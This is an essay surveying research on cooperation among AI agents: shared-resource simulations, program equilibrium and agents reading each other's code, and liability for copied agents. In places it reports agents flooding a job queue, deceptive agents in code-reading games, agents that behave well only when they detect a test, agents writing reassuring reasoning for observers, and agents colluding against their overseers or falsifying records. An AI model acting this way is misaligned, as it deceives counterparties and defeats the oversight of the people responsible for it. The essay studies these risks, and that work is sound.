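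The percentages in the table come from language models that read and labelled the negotiations. These figures are good evidence of how agents justified their choices, but they don't measure how often an agent obeyed a rule when it would have gained by breaking it. One agent wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment", and gave up an advantage to keep its word. Another voted as it had promised while expecting the combined votes to give it third place anyway, and called this "slightly sneaky but honest".

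Suppose an agent appeals to "shortest job first" in 40 rounds and has the shortest job itself in 30 of them. In those 30 rounds, a selfish agent would say the same thing. Only the other ten show whether the agent follows the rule, so researchers would need to check how it voted in those.

Punishment can make agents follow a stated rule, but only if somebody can detect violations. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, calls a sanction without an observable violation "a declared norm, not an enforceable institution". In SCARCE, agents could see each other's bids but not how much time the others had left. An agent could therefore jump the queue under the "nearest deadline" rule by falsely claiming to be desperate, with little risk of discovery. Kumar and colleagues leave to future work whether agents would punish defectors.

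### Copies that make the same choice

Agents built on one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In one Anthropic test, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them gave a code branch the same name ("mvp-game-loop"). When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, though they could have talked to each other and picked different projects. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

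This similarity led to worse results in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but everyone does better if they all cooperate. Anthropic's agents could communicate, yet they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In a more varied group, some players might have kept cooperating and given the others a reason to start again.

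Anthropic also asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot about 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or roughly one for every 20,000 requests. Many requests were presumably repeats for the same job, so we can't tell from these figures how much work went undone. The agents' similarity wasn't necessarily the cause. People with different habits might also flood a queue if there were no penalty for asking again, although copies of the same model are likely to discover the tactic together.

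*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) isolates the effect of similarity more clearly. Nine agents each had one job and one chance to submit it to either of two servers. Server A could complete six jobs and server B could complete two. A had recently been out of order, but the agents saw a record showing that it was working again. With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A, so the group completed about six jobs when eight were possible. Agents using the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, mostly chose B and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

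Each agent had good reason to trust the record. But if the other eight choose A, the ninth has only a six in nine chance of succeeding at A and is certain to succeed at B. If all nine work this out and switch to B, they complete only two jobs. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents all still chose A when told how many competitors they had.

A rule such as "use the server that worked last time" can work quite well for a varied group of people. Some haven't heard which server worked, some don't trust the report and some always use the other server, so they spread out without planning to. Identical agents with identical information lack these differences. In another of Ezaki and colleagues' tests, 16 agents saw how many requests each server had received. In every group, all 16 went to server A, the ten that failed all moved to server B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. The agents finished sooner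 when they couldn't see these counts.

Random choice would help. If each of the nine agents independently chose A 74 per cent of the time, they would complete 7.4 jobs on average, the most that independent choices can achieve. Language models don't reliably randomise on their own, so Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number between 0 and 1 without explaining what the number was for. The table compares groups in which every agent received the same number with groups in which the agents received different numbers.

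| Jobs completed, out of a possible eight | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The researchers used the same numbers equally often in both cases, and the overall share of agents choosing A hardly changed. The gain came from agents in the same group choosing differently from each other. But Haiku ignored the numbers, and GPT-6 Luna almost ignored them. An explicit rule that assigned agents to servers by their numbers worked much better with Haiku.

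Using different models doesn't always solve the problem either. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, calculated that when a resource is scarce, identical agents cause the least overload if each tosses its own coin, and the most if they all learn from the same results. A mixed group of seven agents fell in between. Those agents ran very small, outdated models such as GPT-2, so their results are weak evidence about current agents, but the calculation doesn't depend on the model.

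Unanimous choices are harmless when there is enough for everyone. When Ezaki and colleagues' agents had fewer jobs or one more chance to submit them, they lost nothing by all choosing A first. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to behave less alike than its own did, because they will have different histories and developers.

### When it helps to choose alike

People can drive on either side of the road as long as they all use the same one. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery and co-authors studied how agents reach such conventions. In each round, two agents picked a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, but whole populations settled on one name, much as people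 do in similar experiments.

The populations often favoured a particular name. They chose M over Q in all 40 runs, and X over Y just as consistently. Between F and J, they chose F in 24 of 40 runs, which could easily be chance. Ashery and co-authors also found that a group could develop a strong preference even when its members started with none. Such a bias is harmless when the choice is between letters, but a convention about who goes first in a queue could systematically favour some users without anyone having decided to favour them.

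### Fishing villages of language models

GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known test of whether agents can preserve a shared resource. In its fishing version, agents share a lake for up to 12 months. Each month they decide how much to catch and then discuss what to do next. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity of 100. If the group catches 50 from a full lake, the stock returns to 100, but if it catches 70, the stock recovers only to 60, and the group can then take only 30 a month without shrinking it further.

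Few models sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term consequences of taking too much. Piatti and colleagues found that agents did better when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Considering this is useful on the lake, where every agent should catch less, but it would be less useful with the two servers, where some agents need to act differently from the others.

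Later studies changed the institutions governing the lake. In 2025, Hugo Dante compared groups with and without sanctions, and Prateek Gupta and colleagues studied how groups form norms. In 2026, *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, by Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, added elections, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gave agents unequal power.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents wrote their own laws as short computer programs. They voted on each proposal, and once a law passed, the simulation enforced it in every later round. When the lake had plenty of fish, all the agents survived the full 12 rounds without starving in 75 per cent of runs where they could make laws, compared with 52.5 per cent of runs where they couldn't. This is encouraging, but with 40 runs of each kind,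 the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.211).

When the lake shrank until it could support only four of the five agents, making laws hardly helped, and only 2.5 per cent of these groups avoided starvation. Agents often proposed removing a member, but the group rarely approved it. Approval depended heavily on how the ballot described the law. Rehm showed voters the same law in two forms. They approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the agent that would have to leave at once, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. In two-thirds of votes on the second form, the voter's written reason mentioned the removal, so most voters had noticed it.

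Giving the group a reserve of 100 units to share out raised survival from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. Longer reasoning raised it by the same amount, but the groups that reasoned longer survived by removing members, while those with a reserve mostly kept all five.

### Which of Ostrom's principles researchers have tested

Rehm's experiment, the most direct test of giving agents a say in the rules, suggests that this helps when there are enough resources for everyone and does little when there aren't. Agents can also make too many rules. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents expanded a constitution from 200 words to nearly 10,000 and spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

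Researchers have tested part of the principle of clear boundaries. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Ren, Fu and colleagues, cooperation rose from 0.19 to 0.85 once agents could cut ties with those that didn't contribute. This shows that being able to exclude others is valuable, but not whether a group can keep a boundary when an owner can add any number of copies of an agent.

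Monitoring has had mixed results. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, seeing traffic counts made 16 agents rush back and forth, but it also helped other groups discover that a broken server had recovered. Haiku agents missed 20 per cent of their deadlines when they could see the counts and 74 per cent when they couldn't. Ostrom's farmers also watched the water level, but they were less likely to all react to it at the same time.

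Several experiments include sanctions, among them *Institutional AI*, which tested enforced penalties against collusion. No experiment seems to have tested whether penalties that grow with the offence work better than fixed ones. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes graduated sanctions for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, but acknowledges that they won't deter an agent that doesn't remember them. Limiting how often such an agent can act only contains the damage.

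There also seems to be no direct test of quick, easy dispute resolution, though SCARCE offers a hint that time matters. When Kumar and colleagues counted negotiating time towards the deadline, some agents treated it as a "negotiation tax" and avoided negotiating, which could leave them with a poor slot or none. People also give up on courts that take too long, so the principle may carry over well to agents in this respect.

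### Whether better models would be enough

Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that even agents that each behave well need well-designed institutions, because together they can still exhaust a shared resource. Their position paper for a 2026 workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*. They want researchers to evaluate a model together with the institution it works in. They also call for sanctions that are understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and for ways to repair relations afterwards, rather than simply for more punishment.

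Some evidence supports the opposing view that better individual models will be enough. Poor reasoning caused most of the early failures in GovSim, and longer reasoning saved some of Rehm's starving groups. In SCARCE, the more recent models were the ones that made their own rules. Han found that an institution loses its advantage when a stronger model can do the same work directly.

A more capable model isn't necessarily more cooperative. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that more capable models sometimes helped less, even when they were told to cooperate and lost nothing by helping. Institutions can change this behaviour. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents several ways to support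 cooperation, and contracts and mediation worked best, according to *When Transparency Backfires* (2026).

"Better" could instead mean that a model cares about others' interests. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that agents need this quality as well as good rules. Suppose five boats share a lake where they can safely catch a total of 50 fish in a good month and 30 in a bad one. The crews can tell which kind of month it is, but their contract can't depend on it. A limit of ten fish per boat ruins the lake in bad months, while a limit of six leaves 20 spare fish uncaught in good ones. Selfish crews catch whatever the contract allows. Crews that also value the others' welfare would accept the limit of ten and still take only six in a bad month. Huang and colleagues prove that whenever a contract can't distinguish situations like these, no rules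 it can express will lead self-interested agents to the best outcome. In their GovSim experiments, agents told to care about the group did better under every type of contract. The researchers also warn that selfish agents can exploit such agents, so a group would need some way to verify which agents care about the others.

This is more an addition to institutions than an alternative to them. Three of its authors also worked on the ICML paper. It applies to dilemmas in which some actions are always cooperative, such as catching fewer fish. But in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, neither server is the cooperative choice, because the best choice depends on what the others do. Nine agents that cared deeply about each other could still all pick server A. A better model might learn to choose at random, which would raise the average from 6 jobs to 7.4. To complete all eight jobs every time, the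 agents would need something that tells them apart, such as a place in a queue.

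## Agents that can read each other's code

Agents that care about a group are safe from selfish ones only if they can identify them. One way to do that would be to read each other's code, since a program's code determines what it will do. People have never been able to inspect each other's minds like this, so human experience is a weaker guide here than for markets or cartels.

### How people make promises credible

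People usually make a promise credible by changing what they will be able to do or want to do later. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has reason to believe it will fight. Rulers once exchanged hostages to secure a peace. Deposits and enforceable contracts work the same way. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed such commitments in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

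None of these devices requires anyone to know another person's thoughts or character. A landlord can't tell whether a tenant is careful by nature, but a deposit makes this matter less.

AI agents might be able to commit more directly than people can. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) expects commitment to change if agents can verify parts of each other's internal workings. But agents lack some signals that people rely on, such as visible anger, which can make a threat more believable.

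### A program that cooperates with its own copy

Suppose two companies' agents, A and B, agree to swap research files and never expect to deal with each other again. Each can cooperate by sending the real file or defect by sending a worthless one, and both send at the same time. The table gives A's points first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
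| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because a promise doesn't change the payoffs.

Suppose each company submits a program that can read the other program's code before it acts. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits this idea to Howard in 1988 and its further development to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise.

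If both companies submit this program, each gets 3. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the company that deviated gets at most 1. Neither company can gain by changing only its own program, so this is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. Unlike a cartel, it doesn't depend on future punishment, because the companies meet only once.

But a trivial difference in wording breaks this cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment, a note in the code that doesn't affect what the program does. The two programs are then no longer identical, so both defect. Companies that write their programs separately would almost never match every character. In the 2023 talk *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer called this kind of cooperation "very theoretical and probably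 very brittle".

### Proofs and simulations instead of identical code

A better program would respond to what the other program does, however its author wrote it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced one that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two of these programs meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. But they do cooperate, for the following reason:

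1. If a proof exists that both programs cooperate, each program will find it and cooperate.
2. The logical system that the programs use can verify step 1. It can therefore prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
3. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that when such a system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the claim itself.
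4. So a proof that both cooperate does exist. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The program can't be exploited either. As long as its logic proves only true statements, it will never find a proof that a defector will cooperate.

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Two copies with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough, but *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists how high it must be as an open problem.

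Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that uses simulation instead of proof. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same.

If two of these programs meet, A may simulate B, which may simulate A, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating without simulating anything. After about 19 simulations on average, one cooperates, and all the others copy it. Against one of these programs, a program that always defects gets 5 points in 5 per cent of games and 1 point in the rest, for an average of 1.2, far below the 3 it could get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the method to "tit for tat", a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

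Simulating other programs works less well in groups. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts an average of 1.9 new ones. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls this a "hydra of simulations".

### Why readable code can still lead to bad outcomes

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when the programs can read each other's code. If B's program always defects, no program A submits can get more than 1.

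Very unequal deals can also be equilibria. Suppose A's program defects half the time and B's cooperates, but each always defects if the other's code doesn't match the program it was written to play against. A gets 4 points on average and B gets 1.5. B can't do better by changing its program, because it would then get at most 1. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any achievable division that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself, which here is 1 point. Readable code therefore makes many deals enforceable but doesn't determine which one the parties will choose.

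In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied which equilibrium a population of programs might reach. With eight simple programs, they found equilibria with full cooperation, partial cooperation and no cooperation. They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common, and every population ended up cooperating fully. This is encouraging, but the result could change with the set of programs. When they added two more, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation.

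They also found that a friendlier-sounding rule can do worse, in ways few people would guess from reading the code. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect end up defecting, because Löb's argument works just as well for a proof that both will defect. If the same program meets one that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate, the first program cooperates and gets exploited.

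Readable commitments can also encourage threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. In Clifton's version, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 point and the other gains 1, but each loses 10 if neither swerves. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can force the other to swerve. Each driver therefore has a reason to throw the wheel out first, and if both do so at the same time, they crash.

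AI agents could get into a similar commitment race by publishing programs that have no option to give way. Reading each other's code might help, because an agent could notice the other's commitment before making an incompatible one. But readable code also makes the tactic more attractive, because a commitment only works if the other agent can see it.

Human law makes some commitments easier than others. Courts enforce a promise to deliver a car, but Clifton observes that the law typically doesn't let people arrange to be jailed if they fail to carry out a threat. Code can bind an agent to a threat as firmly as to a promise.

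### Limiting the damage from threats

Clifton discusses several ways to make such conflicts less destructive. One is for an agent to commit to carrying out its threat only if the other rejects an equal split, instead of demanding the whole prize. If both agents do this, they divide the prize peacefully. But if one insists on 60 per cent and the other on 50, they still clash. Committing to a bargaining procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, would be less fragile than committing to a particular split.

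Agents could also replace a fight with a lottery. Suppose agents A and B might fight over an asset worth $100, A would win 60 per cent of the time, and fighting would cost each side $20. A can expect to gain $40 from a fight and B $20. If they draw lots with the same odds, A can expect $60 and B $40. Both do better, provided they agree on the odds and the loser accepts the result.

A third proposal is to give an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that its principal doesn't care about. For example, a company could have its agent protect a worthless file as if it were the customer database. If the file is slightly easier to threaten, a blackmailer should threaten it instead of the database. The agent responds as it would to a threat against the database, but if the blackmailer carries out the threat, the company loses only the file. The blackmailer has to believe that the agent will treat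 the file this way, and letting the blackmailer read the agent's code could help to show that it will.

Levine describes related work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on how principals can change their agents' options and incentives so that no principal does worse, without having to predict how the agents will play. This is useful when there are many equilibria, but the principals must still agree on the change and be able to check that everyone has made it.

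### Experiments with language models

Early attempts to have programs analyse each other went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs written by people for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 per cent of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless one.

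That could be accurate enough to support cooperation. Suppose two agents each cooperate only if they judge the other to be a cooperator, and each judgement is right with probability *a*. With the payoffs above, each agent gets an average of 1 + 3*a* − *a*² points, while an agent that always defects gets 5 − 4*a*. At 88 per cent accuracy, cooperators get 2.87 and a defector gets 1.48. Cooperating gives a higher score whenever accuracy is above about 63 per cent. However, this assumes that defectors are no harder to recognise than cooperators. The programs in the test were not written to fool anyone, but a dishonest agent would try to write code that readers misjudge.

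Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents using the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other. Each pair of programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The agents then read each other's code, rewrote their own programs and played again, for a total of ten versions. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, while others also had instructions either to avoid deception or to use it where it helped.

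The deceptive agents tried more tricks but didn't do much better than their opponents. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first version and much less later, as agents switched to simple strategies like tit for tat. The switch makes sense in a ten-round game, where a program can punish defection without reading code. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether models would find a program equilibrium in a single encounter.

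In a simulation based on these scores, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of only deceptive ones. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, those that simply maximised their score took over. So readable code didn't reliably favour honest agents.

Glass replaced code with ordinary prose. In each round, one player read the other's written strategy, then either split a sum equally or kept it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided which choice the deciding player's strategy implied. Of nine strategies, the best shared only with players that would share with it. Always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last.

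Two other models agreed with more than 96 per cent of Claude's 81 decisions, so the results didn't depend much on which model was the judge. But when two copies of the winning strategy met, sharing and taking were both consistent with the text, and the judge chose sharing. The judge also made sure that every player did what its document said, and we can't assume that a real agent would.

Even here, if every player always took the money, none could gain by changing its strategy. The cooperative strategies also treated players that always share differently. One punished them for rewarding selfish players, while another punished anyone who exploited them. In simulations that started from random mixtures of strategies, the first prevailed about 80 per cent of the time and the second about 20 per cent.

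Agents may not need to read each other's code to cooperate if they know they think alike. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, with full cooperation beginning somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity and never at 100 per cent.

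Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning behind this cooperation is sound. Suppose an agent thinks that if it switches from cooperating to defecting, the other will do the same with probability *b*. By defecting, it expects 5 − 4*b* points, which is less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation if *b* is above one half. But an agent that regards the other's decision as independent of its own will defect even against an exact copy.

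A more practical problem is that most of the models tested relied on meaningless similarity scores. Of the five, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly discounted scores based on random coin tosses or die rolls. A dishonest agent could exploit the other three by inventing a high score.

### Whether a neural network can serve as readable code

A language model's behaviour depends on its prompt and its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set during training. Two agents could check that their weights are identical, but a buyer's agent and a seller's agent will have different prompts, so Tennenholtz's program would defect. Proving how a model will act from its weights is much harder than checking that two sets of weights match. Levine points out that even the engineers who design these systems can often understand their thinking only by reading the text they produce while reasoning.

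An agent's prompt is easy to read but doesn't determine what the agent will do. In Project Deal, the choice of model affected prices more than instructions to bargain aggressively did. Showing the other side the full prompt would also reveal the agent's reservation price, and in Erdogan and colleagues' experiment, full disclosure often reduced the gains from trade.

An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, and investigators of the attack on Hugging Face relied on it. But Levine notes that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. An agent that knows its opponent will read its reasoning also has a motive to write something reassuring.

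For a commitment in code to be credible, the other side would need to verify several things:

- The code it read is the code that is running, and the owner can't replace it before the agent acts.
- The code's behaviour in the real situation is predictable, not just its behaviour in tests.
- The program's output is what actually happens. Clifton gives the example of a robot whose program chooses one button while the robot presses another. In the file swap, a program could choose to cooperate and still send a worthless file.
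- The owner has no second copy of the agent that is free to ignore the commitment.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other but acts differently, the possible outcomes are the same as if neither could read the other's code (leaving aside equilibria in which players choose programs at random). An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test is an example of such a program.

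Partial information can be enough for cooperation, though. In one of their simulations, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 per cent confident that the other was a suitable partner. When the available information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the other program, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Real agents probably wouldn't change so abruptly, but the result suggests that a small improvement in verification could sometimes greatly increase cooperation.

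For now, it may be more practical to have a language model write a short program that makes the decision. The other side then has to understand only a page of code, and might be able to prove something about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents worked this way, although the researchers didn't try to verify the programs formally.

### The closest human analogues

Ordinary contracts already make one side's duty depend on the other's. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* compares them with program equilibrium and gives another example, a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices. If every shop makes this promise, none can win customers by undercutting, and prices can stay at the monopoly level. Agents that read each other's code could collude in the same way, and Duclaux and colleagues worry that such agents might collude against the people overseeing them.

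Published statutes resemble readable code because people can look up the consequences of an action before they take it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) conjectures that some results about programs that reason about each other could apply to human institutions. But judges have to interpret a statute, and a legislature can change it, so nobody can prove from the text alone what a court will decide.

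Treaty inspections let rivals check each other directly. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, which Clifton compares to reading code, countries allowed observation flights over their territory. The flights could reveal tanks and airfields but not what a government intended to do with them. Countries could also leave the treaty, as the United States did in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

Among human institutions, smart contracts come closest to agents that can read each other's code. They are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically by fixed rules, and anyone can read their code. But people may misunderstand code they can read. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in the public code of The DAO, an investment fund, and took about a third of its money. A smart contract also controls only what people have deposited in it. It could hold the payment for a used car until the buyer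 confirms delivery, but it couldn't verify whether the car had been in an accident.

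## Copied agents, contracts and liability

A smart contract can hold a deposit, but most of what people promise each other cannot be secured by a program. A supplier who delivers furniture in March for payment in April relies on being able to find the buyer in April, and on the buyer still having money or a reputation to lose. Contract law, reputation and the legal rules on representatives all depend on these conditions. An owner can copy or delete an AI agent in seconds, so a supplier who deals with one may not know who made the promise or whether that party still exists.

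Suppose a hotel company runs ten copies of its purchasing agent. One copy orders 500 chairs at $40 each, then cancels after learning that another copy has already bought chairs elsewhere. The supplier resells the chairs for $17,000 and loses $3,000. If an employee had placed the order, the supplier would bill the hotel for the loss. With a copied agent, the supplier's ability to recover the money depends on whether anyone can connect the copy to the hotel and on how the law classifies the copy.

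### How records let strangers trade

Medieval merchants often traded with strangers whom they could not easily take to court. In 1990, Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast published a model of how a list of unpaid debts could make such trade possible. They had in mind the law merchant (the customs and private judges of medieval trade) and the fairs of Champagne, where merchants from across Europe met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries.

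In the model, every trader meets a new partner each period and never meets the same one again. Suppose an honest deal earns each side $100, while cheating an honest partner earns $250 and leaves the victim with a loss. Without any records, both would cheat. The model adds a judge, who has no police but keeps a list:

1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge $5 to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment. Nobody deals honestly with a trader who has one.
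2. After the deal, a victim who asked beforehand can complain, which costs $20.
3. The judge orders the cheat to pay the victim $200.
4. The cheat can refuse, but the judge then adds the cheat's name to the list.

A trader in good standing earns $95 per period after the $5 fee. With a discount factor of 0.95, those future profits are worth 95 × 0.95/0.05, or $1,805, so a trader who cheats is better off paying the $200 than losing them. A trader who expects to pay the $200 gains only $50 by cheating, which is less than the $100 from an honest deal. Victims have a reason to complain because the $200 award is more than the $20 cost of complaining. Traders also have a reason to pay the $5 fee, because without it they couldn't complain if a partner cheated them, and the partner could cheat safely.

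The judgment therefore has to be between $150, the extra profit from cheating, and $1,805, the value of a good reputation. Nobody needs to remember anyone else's conduct, and the judge doesn't need the power to seize goods.

Historians dispute how well this describes Champagne. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that public courts, including those of the region's rulers, enforced contracts at the fairs. Their argument weakens the historical case for letting AI agents rely on private records alone, though it doesn't affect the model's logic.

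### When a cheat can return under a new name

The judge's list works only if a name is hard to replace. If a cheat can register again for $5, refusing to pay a judgment costs $5 instead of $1,805. Cheating then earns $245 per deal. A larger judgment doesn't help, because the cheat never pays it. In this example, a new name would have to cost at least $150 to make cheating unprofitable.

Traders can create that cost themselves by treating newcomers badly. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's 2001 study of online markets with free pseudonyms found that newcomers have to "pay their dues", for instance by accepting poor terms until they have a record. Honest newcomers pay these dues too. A person starting a career may be able to tolerate them, but an agent that exists for a single task would never earn them back, so it would have to rely on its owner's reputation.

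Copying also lets many agents use one good name at once. The name in the example is worth $1,805 if it serves one customer per period. If the owner suddenly runs thirteen copies under that name, the copies can cheat thirteen customers before the first complaint reaches the judge. Cheating a customer earns $150 more than an honest deal, so the owner gains an extra $1,950, which is more than the name is worth. A judge could prevent this by limiting how many unfinished deals a name can have at once, much as a bank limits credit.

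Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that agents might erase or falsify the records. They cite work by Harry Pei in which cooperation always breaks down when long-lived traders can manipulate their records, but can sometimes survive among traders who stay for a moderate time. They also ask whether an agent should be banned for good after one accidental breach, since some research suggests that forgetting old offences can support cooperation better than a permanent record.

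Another question is whether agents should be able to sell their track records. People already sell shops along with their names, so this isn't entirely new. But a buyer could replace the model behind a trusted name overnight, and customers would then be relying on the past conduct of an agent that no longer exists.

### One copied skill under three rules

When an owner copies an agent, someone has to decide what the copy is. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) uses a small simulation to show how much this decision matters. The simulation had sixteen route-planning providers, sixteen exact copies of their planning programs and eight customers. The customers posted 64 tasks, with payment set aside in advance, and the tasks competed for four slots of computing time.

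Gurney and Morstatter ran the same tasks under three rules. Under the first, each copy became a new supplier. Under the second, the original provider licensed the copied skill, and a temporary worker with no account did each task and then disappeared. Under the third, the copy became the original's successor. It inherited the original's standing commitment but not its money, and the two shared the duty to perform.

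| | New supplier | Licensed capacity | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the copied skill | The copy | The original provider | The copy |
| Who owes the work | The copy | The temporary worker | The original and its successor together |
| Who gets paid | The copy | The original provider | Whichever of them does the work |
| Participants at the end | 40 | 24, plus 64 temporary workers | 40 |

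The technical record was identical in all three runs, including which planner took each task, the route it found, the checks it passed and when it finished. An investigator with only this record could not work out who owned the skill, who owed the work or who should receive the money. Better logs of what agents do, which many people propose as a basis for accountability, would therefore not be enough without a rule about what the agents are.

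The identical record is unsurprising because the three runs shared the same tasks and underlying software. The simulation shows that the three rules are coherent enough to run, but Gurney and Morstatter are clear that it provides no evidence about efficiency, incentives or realism. Every task succeeded, so nobody had to pay for a broken promise.

The differences would matter a great deal if a task failed. If similar rules applied to the hotel's purchasing agent, the supplier of the chairs would be in three quite different positions:

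- If the copy were an independent party, it would owe the $3,000, but a new copy may have an empty account.
- If the copy were a temporary worker, the party that owed performance would have no account at all and would already have disappeared. A sensible version of this rule would make the licensor pay, just as a building contractor usually answers for a subcontractor.
- If the copies shared their duties, the supplier could turn to the original agent, which might have money. But then one copy's mistake would cost the others, and they would have a reason to watch each other closely or to leave the group.

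Gurney and Morstatter use the simulation to support a broader claim that the human record is "of size one in the capacities that matter for agents". A service contract between people bundles a lasting identity, a skill, a duty to perform, control over the work, liability and a right to payment. This suits people because they can't copy a skill into someone else and each remains one person. If agents don't share those limits, the familiar bundles may be only a few of those that would work.

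The claim seems right about copying but a little too strong overall. Companies have long separated ownership from work and from liability, and they can merge, split and outlive their founders. That gives history more variety than a sample of one, although people ran all of these companies. Gurney and Morstatter looked for a human equivalent of the successor rule in areas of law including licensing, agency and company succession. They found rules similar to parts of it, but none that matched the whole. They accept that a wider search might keep leading back to familiar institutions, which would be evidence that those institutions have a more basic cause than human limits.

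### Contracts that no person has read

Current law mostly avoids the question of what a copy is by treating the software's actions as those of whoever uses it. In the United States, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The hotel therefore can't get out of the order for chairs just because no employee saw it.

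The drafters' official comments assume that an electronic agent works within its preset programming, but add that courts could extend the definition if programs learned to act autonomously. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Neither act explains in detail when an action is attributable to someone, which leaves the hard cases to other law.

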